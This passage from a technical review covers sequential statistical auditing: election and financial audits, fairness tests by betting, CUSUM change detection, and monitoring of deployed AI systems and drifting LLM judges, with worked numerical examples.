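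Direct selection therefore needs more ballots in a larger election, unlike the other methods. At a 1% margin, it takes about 20,000 in an average congressional district, 40,000 in Connecticut and 120,000 in California, while polling takes 89,000 in each. At a 0.5% margin in the district, polling would need every ballot cast, while direct selection would need about 30,000. At 3%, polling needs no more ballots than direct selection in the district and far fewer in either state. Direct selection is useful mainly in very close races where officials can't easily find individual ballots. If they can, ordinary comparison takes about 1,000 ballots at a 1% margin in any of these places.

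All these audits also need an accurate count of the ballots in each batch, called a manifest, because auditors use it to give every ballot an equal chance of being drawn. Suppose one batch contains 49 ballots, all for the reported winner, and another contains 51, all for the reported loser. If the manifest swaps the two sizes, a polling sample will favour the reported winner by two points on average, even though the other candidate got more votes. An AI operator whose log leaves out some decisions has a similar problem.

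Counting every ballot to make the manifest can take far longer than the rest of the audit. Fuller and colleagues estimate that it would take almost 14,000 hours in California. They suggest estimating the size of each batch to within about 5%, by weighing it or measuring the stack, and using these estimates to rule out large errors in the machine's count. People then count a random selection of batches exactly. At a 3% margin, they would count about 21,000 ballots instead of 16 million. The comparison sample would grow from 263 ballots to 836 to allow for the remaining uncertainty, but the whole audit would take about 32 hours.

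That estimate comes from a model of how long each step takes, not from a trial. Under the proposed check, a single sampled batch whose size is off by more than a small tolerance makes the audit inconclusive. For a batch of 100 ballots, the machine's count has to be exactly right. Fuller and colleagues suggest that a sequential test such as Wald's could allow a few inaccurate batches.

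## Sequential tests on risk-weighted samples: accounts and fairness

Election officials give every ballot the same chance of selection, while accountants are usually more likely to select large payments, and AI developers outputs that look risky. A sequential test still works on such a sample if the auditor weights each result by the inverse of its selection probability, which keeps the bets fair when nothing is wrong. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this kind of test on AI systems. The test's false-alarm rate stays within its limit even if the auditor chooses items based on earlier results and stops at any point.

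Unequal sampling therefore causes no extra false alarms, but it can greatly change how long the test takes to detect a real problem.

### Sampling payments by value

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts election audits to company accounts. An auditor has to give reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, but checking every payment would cost too much. The method estimates the misstated share of total value and stops sampling when a confidence sequence, the running interval from the previous section, is no wider than a chosen limit ε.

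Let wᵢ be payment i's share of the total reported value and fᵢ the fraction of that payment that is misstated, from 0 (correct) to 1 (wrong in full). The target is m = Σwᵢfᵢ. The audit repeats five steps:

1. Give each unchecked payment a chance qᵢ of being drawn next.
2. Draw one and find its fᵢ.
3. Calculate Z = wᵢfᵢ/qᵢ, which on average equals the misstated share still hidden in the unchecked payments.
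4. For every possible value of m, multiply a gambler's money by 1 + λ(Z − μ), where μ is m minus the misstatement already found. The bet λ can depend only on earlier results.
5. Rule out each m for which the money has reached 1/α, and stop if the values left span ε or less.

For example, a gambler who doubts that 10% of the value is misstated can bet λ = −1. Each correct payment then multiplies the money by 1.1, so 32 correct payments in a row turn $1 into more than $20, which is enough to rule out 10% misstatement at α = 5%.

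The misstated value is also certain to be at least the amount already found and at most that amount plus the value of the unchecked payments. Auditors who wanted complete certainty would therefore check the largest payments first and stop when the rest made up less than ε of the total. Auditors who sample at random can stop earlier because they accept a small risk of error.

Sampling by value, with qᵢ proportional to wᵢ, suits this target because it keeps Z within a narrow range. On the first draw, Z equals fᵢ, which is between 0 and 1. Suppose a company makes a million payments totaling $100 million, of which 100,000 are for $900 and 900,000 are for about $11. Under uniform sampling, a $900 payment that is entirely wrong gives Z = 9, and an $11 payment that is entirely wrong gives 0.11. If 5% of the payments in each group are entirely wrong, the variance of Z is 8.5 times as high as under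 sampling by value. The wider range also forces the gambler to make smaller bets in some of the games, since no result may leave the gambler with less than zero.

### What the simulations found

Shekhar and colleagues simulated ledgers of 200 transactions in which the large transactions averaged 10 to 1,000 times the size of the small ones. They ran 500 trials with ε and α both at 5%. Without the two certain limits, uniform sampling always had to check all 200 transactions. Sampling by value stopped much earlier, with or without the limits, and its advantage was greatest when only a few transactions were large. They chart these savings but give no averages.

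Suppose 40 of the 200 transactions are 100 times as large as the other 160. With only the certain limits, uniform sampling would need about 190 checks to reach a 5-point interval, while sampling by value would need about 47. Betting could shorten either audit.

They also built 250-transaction ledgers from house sales in King County, Washington, using the sale price as the reported value. Sampling by value again did much better than uniform sampling. The misstatements were artificial, though, so neither experiment shows how the method performs on errors in real company accounts.

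### Adding a predictive score

As with unpaid tax, drawing payments in proportion to the amount misstated, wᵢfᵢ, would remove all the noise. An auditor doesn't know fᵢ in advance, but if an AI system predicts it with a score Sᵢ, the auditor can draw in proportion to wᵢSᵢ instead. If every score is within 10% of the true fᵢ, even the first Z is within about 22% of the total misstated share. In simulations with scores that accurate, drawing in proportion to wᵢSᵢ needed fewer checks than sampling by value alone.

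The rule needs a guarantee of accuracy, because a near-zero score for a badly misstated payment makes Z enormous. When auditors can't give that guarantee, Shekhar and colleagues keep the sampling by value and use the score only to reduce noise. They replace Z with

Z + β(S − S̄),

where S̄ is the average score expected under the current sampling probabilities. The added term averages zero, so the bet stays fair. If high scores have gone with high values of Z so far, β becomes negative and removes the part of the result that the score predicted. If the score has predicted nothing, β stays near zero.

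In the house-sales test, the scores had a correlation of 0.71 or 0.82 with the true misstatements, and the better scores saved more checks. A very poor score can still undermine the audit, but this approach limits the damage. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which audits wrong labels in datasets, reports that its method typically needed substantially fewer checks than competing sequential methods.

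### Small errors across many small payments

Sampling by value is weak at detecting a fault that affects many low-value payments. Suppose the error rate among the company's 900,000 small payments doubles from 5% to 10%. That makes another 45,000 payments wrong, but they are worth only $500,000, or 0.5% of the total value.

By the first section's formula, detecting this rise takes about 150 checks of small payments. Small payments make up 90% of a uniform sample but only 10% of a sample drawn by value, so the auditor needs about 170 checks in total when sampling uniformly and 1,500 when sampling by value. An auditor who sampled by value and looked only at the overall misstated share would need about 12,100, because that share rises only from 5% to 5.5%.

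The stopping rule makes this worse. An audit that stops after 500 payments has checked about 50 small ones. On average, it would find five errors among them instead of 2.5, a difference too small to notice. In the ledger of 200 transactions, the 160 small ones make up 3.8% of the value. An auditor who checked the 40 large ones could stop with a valid 5-point interval even if every small transaction was wrong.

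This follows from the choice of target. If the auditor wants to know whether the total is roughly right, $500,000 out of $100 million may not matter. It matters to an operator who wants to know whether a system treats 900,000 customers correctly. Such an operator can draw half the payments by value and half uniformly:

| How the auditor draws payments | Checks to estimate the misstated share to within 2.5 points | Checks to detect a doubled error rate among small payments |
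|---|---|---|
| By value | 290 | 1,500 |
| Half by value, half uniformly | 490 | 300 |
| Uniformly | 2,480 | 170 |

The middle column uses an ordinary 95% interval, but a confidence sequence would need more checks in every row. The mixed sample needs 67% more checks than sampling by value for the first purpose and 80% fewer for the second. The auditor still has to test the small payments separately, because the rise would not show in the overall total.

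Sampling by reported value also tends to miss understated payments. A $9,000 payment entered as $9 has a thousandth of the chance of selection it should have. Shekhar and colleagues assume that no misstatement exceeds the reported amount, which excludes this case.

### Betting against equal treatment

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses the same approach to test whether a model treats two groups equally. The model's output, Y, is a decision (0 or 1) or a score between 0 and 1. The test can compare everyone in the two groups, or only people with the same actual outcome, such as those who defaulted on a loan.

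A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the groups' averages differ. After seeing one output from each group, the gambler multiplies the money by

1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁).

With λ = 0.2, the money grows by 20% if the model approves the person from group 0 and refuses the one from group 1. It shrinks by 20% in the opposite case and stays the same if both get the same decision. An algorithm adjusts λ between −0.5 and 0.5 after each pair, so the gambler doesn't have to know in advance which group the model favours. The auditor reports unequal treatment when the money reaches 1/α.

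If the true gap between the averages is δ, the expected number of pairs is at most a constant times

(1/δ²) ln(1/(δ²α)).

Apart from the logarithm, this is the usual inverse-square relationship. The formula describes how the required number of pairs grows, but it is of little use for planning because the constants in the proof are very large. If a model approves 55% of one group and 45% of the other, the explicit bound at α = 5% is about 103,000 pairs. A gambler who made the best fixed bet from the start would need about 300 pairs on average.

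Many auditors want to allow a small gap. Chugg and colleagues handle a tolerance ε by splitting the money between two games, one for each direction, and the number of pairs needed then grows with 1/(δ − ε)². With a tolerance ε of 5 points and a true gap δ of 6, the test needs 36 times as many pairs as a test of exact equality, ignoring the logarithmic factor. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) found this difficulty in practice, with ambiguous results near regulatory thresholds.

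If the budget runs out before an alarm, the auditor may draw one random number U between 0 and 1 and report a gap if the money is at least U/α. With $8 and α = 5%, the chance of an alarm is 40%. This extra step adds power without exceeding the false-alarm limit, but a regulator would find it hard to defend an accusation of discrimination that depended on a random number.

### What a minimum sampling rate buys

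Organisations often have data that they collected for another purpose, under rules that changed over time. Chugg and colleagues correct for this by giving each output a weight

ω = (share of such people in the population) / (their share in the sample).

The weights use the sampling rule in force when the auditor drew the output. The money is now multiplied by

1 + λL(ω₀Y₀ − ω₁Y₁),

where L is half the smallest ratio of sampling share to population share for any kind of person in either group. Without L, a single output with a large weight could wipe out more than the gambler has. The auditor recalculates L whenever the sampling rule changes, so a badly unbalanced month slows only that month's bets.

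With the lowest L over the whole audit, the bound on the expected number of pairs becomes a constant times

(1/(δL)²) ln(1/((δL)²α)).

Chugg and colleagues describe the penalty for uneven sampling as a factor of roughly 1/L, but this formula contains 1/L² because the proof allows for the noisiest possible results. The variance of the weighted difference grows no faster than 1/L, so their description is closer to what an auditor should expect.

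A floor on the sampling rate sets a maximum weight and therefore limits the delay. Suppose 90% of the claims in each group are low-stakes, the error rates are near 5%, and the auditor wants to detect a small gap between the groups:

| Share of reviews for low-stakes claims | Largest weight | Approximate pairs needed, relative to uniform sampling | Proven limit, relative to uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
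| 90% (uniform) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 3 | 2.8 | 9 |
| 5% | 18 | 17 | 324 |

The last column leaves out the logarithm. As the low-stakes share approaches zero, the delay grows without limit, but the test still raises no more false alarms than before. An operator could therefore run such a test for years, see no alarm and wrongly take this as evidence of equal treatment.

An auditor can also combine confidence sequences with the prediction-based estimates described earlier, as *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) and *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) do. This can reduce the noise, but the auditor still needs a floor.

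### Experiments with unequal samples

Chugg and colleagues trained ordinary models that turned out to treat groups unequally. The gap between groups was about 3 points on credit defaults, 9 on US census data and 6 on synthetic health-insurance data. (The 9-point figure comes from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 1.1, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1.) To measure false alarms, they removed the gap by adding a constant to the lower-scoring group's scores.

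They compared betting with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how often chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one. One version repeated the test after each new batch without adjusting the false-alarm rate, while the other halved the permitted rate with each batch. Over 300 repetitions, the unadjusted version beat betting only in a few cases, where its false-alarm rate was above 50%. The adjusted version was too conservative and usually slower than betting.

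In another experiment, the model was fair for the first 400 steps and unfair afterwards. The betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit, but the false-alarm rate of even the adjusted permutation test sometimes exceeded 10%.

The insurance data provided the test of unequal sampling. The researchers drew people from four regions under three rules:

| Sampling rule | Northeast | Northwest | Southeast | Southwest |
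|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Second | 5% | 15% | 25% | 55% |
| Third | 5% | 10% | 15% | 70% |

Betting took longer under all three rules than with a uniform sample, but it was still faster than the adjusted permutation test, even though that test used uniform data. These rules are fairly mild. If each region held a quarter of the population, the largest weights would be 2.5, 5 and 5, and the average squared weights would be 1.3, 2.0 and 2.4. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases where an operator gives most items almost no chance of review.

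### Groups too small for a random sample

Setting a minimum chance of selection for each item doesn't guarantee enough items from a small group. Mahato and Dhungana (2026) simulated this problem in *ProxyGuard*, which develops a method to check whether synthetic or substitute data can stand in for real data. Their simulation required an error rate below 10% in a group that made up 2% of records. The sound candidates had a true error rate of 4%. Power here means the chance of certifying a sound candidate, not of detecting a fault.

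| Total random sample | Group records in it, on average | Power | Group records when fixed in advance | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0% | 250 | 96.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0% | 500 | 100% |
| 2,500 | 50 | 9.0% | 1,000 | 100% |

The random samples failed because they contained too few group records. A candidate with a 10% error rate has a 35% chance of showing no errors in ten records, so an error-free result is weak evidence. With six candidates to test and a total false-certification rate of 5%, the first certification requires at least 46 group records without an error. A random sample needs 2,300 records to contain that many on average. Even then, a sound candidate with a 4% error rate would usually have at least one error among those 46.

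Fixing the group's sample size can mean screening many more records than the sample needs. Mahato and Dhungana note that finding 500 group records may require screening about 25,000. This takes little effort if the system's log already includes group membership, but a lot if someone has to read each record to determine it.

The same problem affects an auditor looking for a fault. If the error rate doubles from 5% to 10% in a group that makes up 2% of claims, 150 reviews within the group give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A uniform sample would need 7,500 reviews to include that many from the group.

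### A floor and a stopping rule for an AI system

Suppose the operator of the claims system wants to detect a rise in its overall error rate while still reviewing many risky claims. The example makes these assumptions:

- The system decides a million claims a month, and people review 2,000 of them.
- A risk score marks a tenth of the claims as high-risk before anyone reviews them. Normally, 20% of high-risk decisions and 3.33% of the others are wrong, or exactly 5% overall.
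- Reviewers make no mistakes, and errors occur independently.
- The auditor accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.
- The fault is present when the test starts. It affects only low-risk claims and raises the overall error rate to 6%.

To set the floor, the operator draws half of the reviews uniformly from all claims and the other half from the high-risk tenth. Every claim then has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of review, half the rate if all reviews were drawn uniformly. On average, 900 reviews a month go to low-risk claims, which get a weight of 2, and 1,100 go to high-risk claims, which get a weight of 0.18.

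The stopping rule starts with a balance of $1. After each review, the auditor multiplies the balance by 1 + 0.16(ωY − 0.05), where Y is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The multiplier is 1.312 for an error on a low-risk claim, 1.021 for an error on a high-risk claim and 0.992 for a correct decision. The auditor raises the alarm when the balance reaches $20.

For a rise of exactly one point, the alarm takes about 4,060 reviews on average, or two months, and has about an 80% chance of coming within three months. A single fixed-size test would need about 4,160 reviews for 80% power, so stopping early saves almost no reviews. The sequential test is much faster when the fault is larger, taking about 470 reviews, or a week, if the overall error rate rises to 10%.

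Without the floor, the operator might give low-risk claims only 5% of the reviews. Each low-risk claim reviewed would then have a weight of 18, and detecting the one-point rise would take about 18 months, even with a bet suited to those weights. By then the system would have made about 179,000 extra errors, compared with 20,000 under the floor. But with the floor, reviewers check fewer risky claims and would find about 250 errors a month instead of 380. Giving up those 130 corrections a month seems reasonable unless high-risk errors do far more harm than the others or such a fault is extremely unlikely.

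The operator would need a separate sample, such as the 150 reviews calculated above, for each small group it wanted to protect, and a separate false-alarm rate for that group's test.

The least realistic assumption is that the fault is there from the start. While the system is healthy, the gambler's money typically falls by about 73% a month. If the one-point rise began after a healthy year, the money would first have to recover, and the alarm would take about 13 months instead of two. Starting a new $1 test every month would avoid this delay, but each test would carry its own false-alarm risk of up to 5%.

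## Continuous monitoring when an AI does the reviewing

Operators of a deployed AI system usually face the harder case from the last example, a fault that appears after the system has been working correctly. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists what can change after release, including the requests, the users, the documents the system looks up and the model itself. Many operators now have a language model score every output and ask people to label only a fraction. This gives them far more data, but the model that does the scoring can also change.

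### Detecting a change at an unknown time

All the data in a single audit help answer one question about one period, but in continuous monitoring a bias could appear at any time, and results from before it appeared only dilute the evidence.

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, deals with this by discarding evidence that the system is healthy. Whenever Wald's likelihood ratio for the claims system falls below 1, the auditor resets it to 1, so a healthy year no longer delays detection of a later problem. Suppose people check 2,000 random claims a month and the alarm goes off at a ratio of about 110. If the system is healthy, a false alarm then occurs about once in five years. A rise from 5% to 6% takes about 3,800 reviews to detect on average, or just under two months, whenever it begins.

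An auditor can also track the weekly error rate on a CUSUM chart. If a healthy system's error rate is 5%, a sample of 475 random reviews a week, or about 2,000 a month, gives a weekly rate with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each week, the auditor subtracts 5% and an allowance k from the observed rate, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. With k = 0.5 percentage points, a week at 6.8% adds 1.3 to the total and a week at 5.2% subtracts 0.3. The alarm goes off when the total passes a limit h. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* advises setting k to half the rise the auditor wants to detect. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, no other CUSUM chart with the same average time between false alarms detects that rise faster.

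JMP, a maker of statistics software, gives average times to an alarm for k = 0.5 and h = 5. It compares them with the older Shewhart chart, which looks at each result alone and normally raises an alarm at three standard deviations. For the claims system, they translate into:

| Rise in error rate | Weeks to alarm, each week alone | Weeks to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
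| 0.25 points | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 points | 155 | 38 |
| 1 point | 44 | 10 |
| 2 points | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 points | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM is much better at detecting small, lasting rises because it adds up weekly deviations that are each unremarkable. Halving the size of the rise still makes detection take nearly four times as long.

### Delay against false alarms

Statisticians call the average time to a false alarm the average run length. Controlling it is a weaker guarantee than the 5% limit on ever raising a false alarm. With an average of 465 weeks, the chance of a false alarm in any one year is about 11%, and a chart that runs long enough is certain to produce one. Capping the probability instead often delays detection, as *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that a guaranteed run length covers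 only the first false alarm, not the number that follow if the operator keeps restarting the detector.

Making false alarms rarer delays detection only a little. In the claims example, going from one false alarm every five years to one every 20 adds about 1,400 reviews to the time needed to detect a one-point rise. Detecting smaller rises takes much longer. Even a chart tuned to a 0.1-point rise would take about 26 months to find it if the operator accepted a false alarm every five years. An alarm would then come only about twice as soon with the rise as without it, so it would be weak evidence of a fault.

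The betting tests from the election audits have a version for this problem. Before each review, a new gambler joins with $1 and bets that the error rate has risen. The CUSUM version tracks the richest gambler, and the Shiryaev–Roberts version adds up everybody's money. While the error rate has not risen, the bets are fair, so the gamblers' expected total equals what they brought, $1 per review. If the alarm goes off at a total of $120,000, the average number of reviews before a false alarm is at least 120,000.

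### Did the system change, or the judge?

If the scores come from a language model, a falling average can mean a worse system or a stricter judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a way to tell them apart. A cheap model scores every answer, and a stronger one scores a 30% sample. One set of bets tests for a drop in quality. A second set tests for a change in the strong judge, using 200 anchor items that people labelled before monitoring began. After every fifth answer, the current strong judge rescores one anchor, drawn at random. The anchors are stored text with fixed labels, so a worse system can't affect them, and a shift in the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels means the judge has changed.

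Li used 1,498 chatbot answers from the dataset HelpSteer2, which people had rated on five qualities, and 1,498 summaries from TL;DR, rated on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with any change at item 300, and he ran 60 streams per condition. He changed the judge in three ways:

- He replaced it with a newer, more lenient model, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.
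- He gave the same model a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and all scores by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.
- He subtracted 0.25 from the scores and added noise.

Three tests then used the same anchor scores. The first, which Li calls the industry default, compares a rolling window with the baseline after every anchor, at a 5% false-alarm rate each time and with no correction for repetition. The second is Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, with an alarm threshold that Li set on 60 other unchanged streams. The third is the betting test. The last three columns below give the share of changes detected and the median delay in stream items:

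| Data and test | False alarms, unchanged streams | Lenient model | Stricter prompt | Artificial shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, rolling | 75% | 73%, 130 | 73%, 138 | 73%, 40 |
| HelpSteer2, Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8%, 555 | 65%, 530 | 100%, 295 |
| HelpSteer2, betting | 3% | 97%, 498 | 97%, 370 | 97%, 120 |
| TL;DR, rolling | 67% | 83%, 168 | 83%, 72 | 83%, 50 |
| TL;DR, Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40%, 550 | 100%, 248 | 100%, 165 |
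| TL;DR, betting | 3% | 83%, 555 | 100%, 205 | 100%, 140 |

The rolling test's alarms are very weak evidence of a change, although the test appears to detect changes quickly. On HelpSteer2, it raised an alarm in 16 of the 60 streams before anything changed, and in all of the other 44 afterwards, whatever the change was. Judging by the unchanged streams, about 29 of those 44 would have had an alarm without any change.

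With 60 streams, the difference in false alarms between Page–Hinkley and betting (five against two on HelpSteer2) is too small to matter, but the difference in detecting the lenient model does matter. A classical chart tuned to smaller shifts might have done better, so the result doesn't show that betting always beats CUSUM.

### Blaming the right one

A change in the judge can be mistaken for a change in the system if the quality monitor raises its alarm first. Li therefore delays each quality alarm for a set number of items and attributes it to the judge if the anchors also trigger an alarm by then. With the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2, a wait of 50 items led to the wrong verdict, "system", in 29 of 120 runs. A wait of 300 items reduced that to 10 runs on HelpSteer2 and to none on TL;DR. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, the artificial shift led to the wrong verdict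 in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2.

Li proves a limit on how often the method attributes a change to the judge when only the system has changed. He also concludes that the method guarantees a limit on the opposite error, attributing a change in the judge to the system, but he does not prove this. His results show that this error depends on how quickly the anchors react. If both have changed, the method is designed to report "judge", so a real fault can stay hidden until the operator has recalibrated the judge.

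The experiments also reused stored scores, which made the baseline exact. A live judge may score the same anchor differently from run to run, so an operator would have to estimate the baseline. A test that runs long enough will eventually raise an alarm over a small error in that estimate.

### How much judges change

A new version of an AI judge can score very differently from the old one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 school essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. The average score shifted in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A school that switched versions between grading two equally good classes could have wrongly concluded that the second class wrote much worse.

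Rescoring 20 essays with both versions of the judge was enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest shift needed about 100. The check needs few essays because it compares the new and old scores for the same essay, which removes most of the noise. It also works without human labels, which are needed only to tell which version is closer to people's judgement.

An average can miss other kinds of change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three judges on research proposals. One new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. Choosing the top 30% by its scores would have replaced 59% of the proposals that the old version selected. Adding a constant to the scores can't restore the distinctions between proposals. A test of the average gap, like Li's, would also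 miss a change in how a judge ranks items if its average stayed the same.

Another new version was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the wider pool, where the difference could have been due to chance. Zhang and Yang had chosen some anchors because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed. Anchors that don't resemble the system's real work can therefore exaggerate a shift, and presumably hide one too.

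### Why a million scores are not enough

At the prices Li used, scoring a million items costs $195 with the cheap judge and $1,560 with the strong one. Scoring that many items almost eliminates random noise. The AI model in the earlier claims example flags 8.75% of claims, and over a million claims the standard error of that share is 0.03 percentage points. If the true error rate rises from 5% to 5.1%, the flagged share rises by about 0.075 points, which a month of scores would usually reveal.

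But the same increase appears if the system is unchanged and the judge starts to flag 5.08% of correct decisions instead of 5%. If that rate may have moved by half a percentage point, the estimated error rate can be off by 0.6 percentage points, whether the judge scores ten thousand claims or a million. Scoring each claim several times doesn't help either, because it makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias (Sunkavalli).

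The operator can check that the judge hasn't changed by keeping a fixed copy or rescoring stored claims, but an unchanged judge may still be less accurate on this month's claims than it was on last year's. To measure that, people have to label new claims chosen at random, and the number of labels limits how small a change the operator can detect. With 2,000 labels a month, and the judge's predictions used to reduce the noise as described earlier, the operator can detect a rise of about one point from one month's data. Adding more AI scores wouldn't make smaller rises detectable. Detecting a 0.1-point rise would take about 197,000 labels, or about eight years at that rate.

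### Betting on what has changed in a stream of text

So far, the auditor has known what to measure. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the gambler work it out from the data. Before each new item, the gambler guesses when the stream changed and trains a classifier to separate items before that point from those after it. The classifier scores the new item, and the gambler wins if the score is higher than the average for 30 stored items from before monitoring. If M is the total so far and r is the difference between the two scores, the new total is

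(1 + M)(1 + 0.5r).

The extra 1 is the new gambler's dollar. The guess can be as complicated as the gambler likes, as long as it uses only earlier items and none of the 30 stored ones. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.

Zhou and colleagues injected three shifts, raising the share of restaurant reviews mentioning atmosphere from 52% to 88%, the share of bird photographs showing a yellow bill from 17% to 64%, and the share showing a white crown from 30% to 95%. The language-model version detected the shift in the reviews fastest, and a combination of methods was fastest on the photographs. A fixed monitor that looked for a written description of the true change was surprisingly slow on the reviews.

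They also used notes that an AI scribe had drafted for rheumatologists at a University of California, San Francisco hospital before and after a known model update in February 2026. The adaptive monitors again detected the change faster than the fixed ones. The answers to the monitors' questions showed that doctors were removing less unnecessary text from the drafts, as the doctors had reported. On the questions about unnecessary content, the average share of notes with a "yes" fell from 79% to 60%.

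These shifts are so large that someone who already knew to look for mentions of atmosphere could detect the change from 52% to 88% with about nine reviews. The experiments therefore test how quickly a monitor can discover what has changed, not how small a change it can detect. The smallest injected shift was 36 points, and the results provide no evidence that the method would find a one-point shift in a reasonable time.

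The small baseline of 30 stored reviews is also an obstacle. If 52% of reviews mention atmosphere, the share among 30 reviews has a standard error of nine percentage points, and reducing that to one point would take about 2,500 reviews. The proof that false alarms stay rare also applies only as the stored set grows, although 30 items were enough in the simulations. The language model that answers the questions must not change during monitoring, so the operator still has to check it for changes.

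### When the truth arrives late

Reviewers sometimes can't tell at once whether a decision was right. A bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains weeks later. If the claims operator had to wait two months for each verdict, a one-point rise would cause 20,000 extra errors before the first relevant verdict arrived. The CUSUM chart would then need nearly two more months to detect the rise, bringing the total to about 39,000 extra errors.

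If people report large errors sooner than small ones, recent decisions will seem to contain fewer small errors than older decisions. An operator should therefore compare decisions at the same age, for example by counting only the errors reported within 30 days of each decision.

Some operators monitor the inputs and the model's confidence while they wait for verdicts. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on 590,540 online payments. When he added noise to three of the inputs, the monitors reacted in every period. When he left the inputs alone and relabelled fraudulent payments as legitimate until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2%, the readings did not change, because the monitors never use the labels. The experiment is artificial, but real fraudsters also try to make their payments look ordinary. The best remedy is to get faster verdicts on a small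 random sample, for instance by phoning customers instead of waiting for complaints.

### When the mix of requests changes

A change in the mix of claims can raise the overall error rate even if neither the system nor the judge has changed. With the earlier error rates of 20% for high-risk claims and 3.33% for the others, the overall rate rises from 5% to 6% if the high-risk share grows from 10% to 16%. A fall in the high-risk share can also hide a fault. If the share falls to 4% while a fault adds one percentage point to the error rate in both groups, the overall rate stays at 5%.

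An operator can correct for this by calculating the error rate in each group and averaging the rates, weighted by the groups' original proportions. The corrected rate stays at 5% in the first case and rises to 6% in the second. The system's log gives the size of each group, so the correction takes no extra human reviews as long as every group still gets enough of them. It doesn't help if the claims within a group become harder in a way the log doesn't record.

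Monitoring each group separately also prevents dilution. In Li's experiments, monitors that pooled all topics never detected a mild fault in one topic, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic could detect it with the same amount of scoring.

The operator can also rerun stored claims through the current system and have people check the decisions that differ. Each check reacts to different changes:

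| What has changed | AI scores of new claims | Stored decisions, rescored by the judge | Stored claims, rerun through the system | Human checks of new claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The system | Usually | No | Usually | Yes |
| The mix of claims | Usually | No | No | Yes |
| A new kind of claim that both system and judge get wrong | Often not | No | No | Yes |

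The ordinary error rate should still be reported alongside the rate corrected for the mix of claims. If a harder mix raises the ordinary rate from 5% to 6%, engineers may have no fault to fix, but clinics still receive 10,000 more wrong decisions a month.
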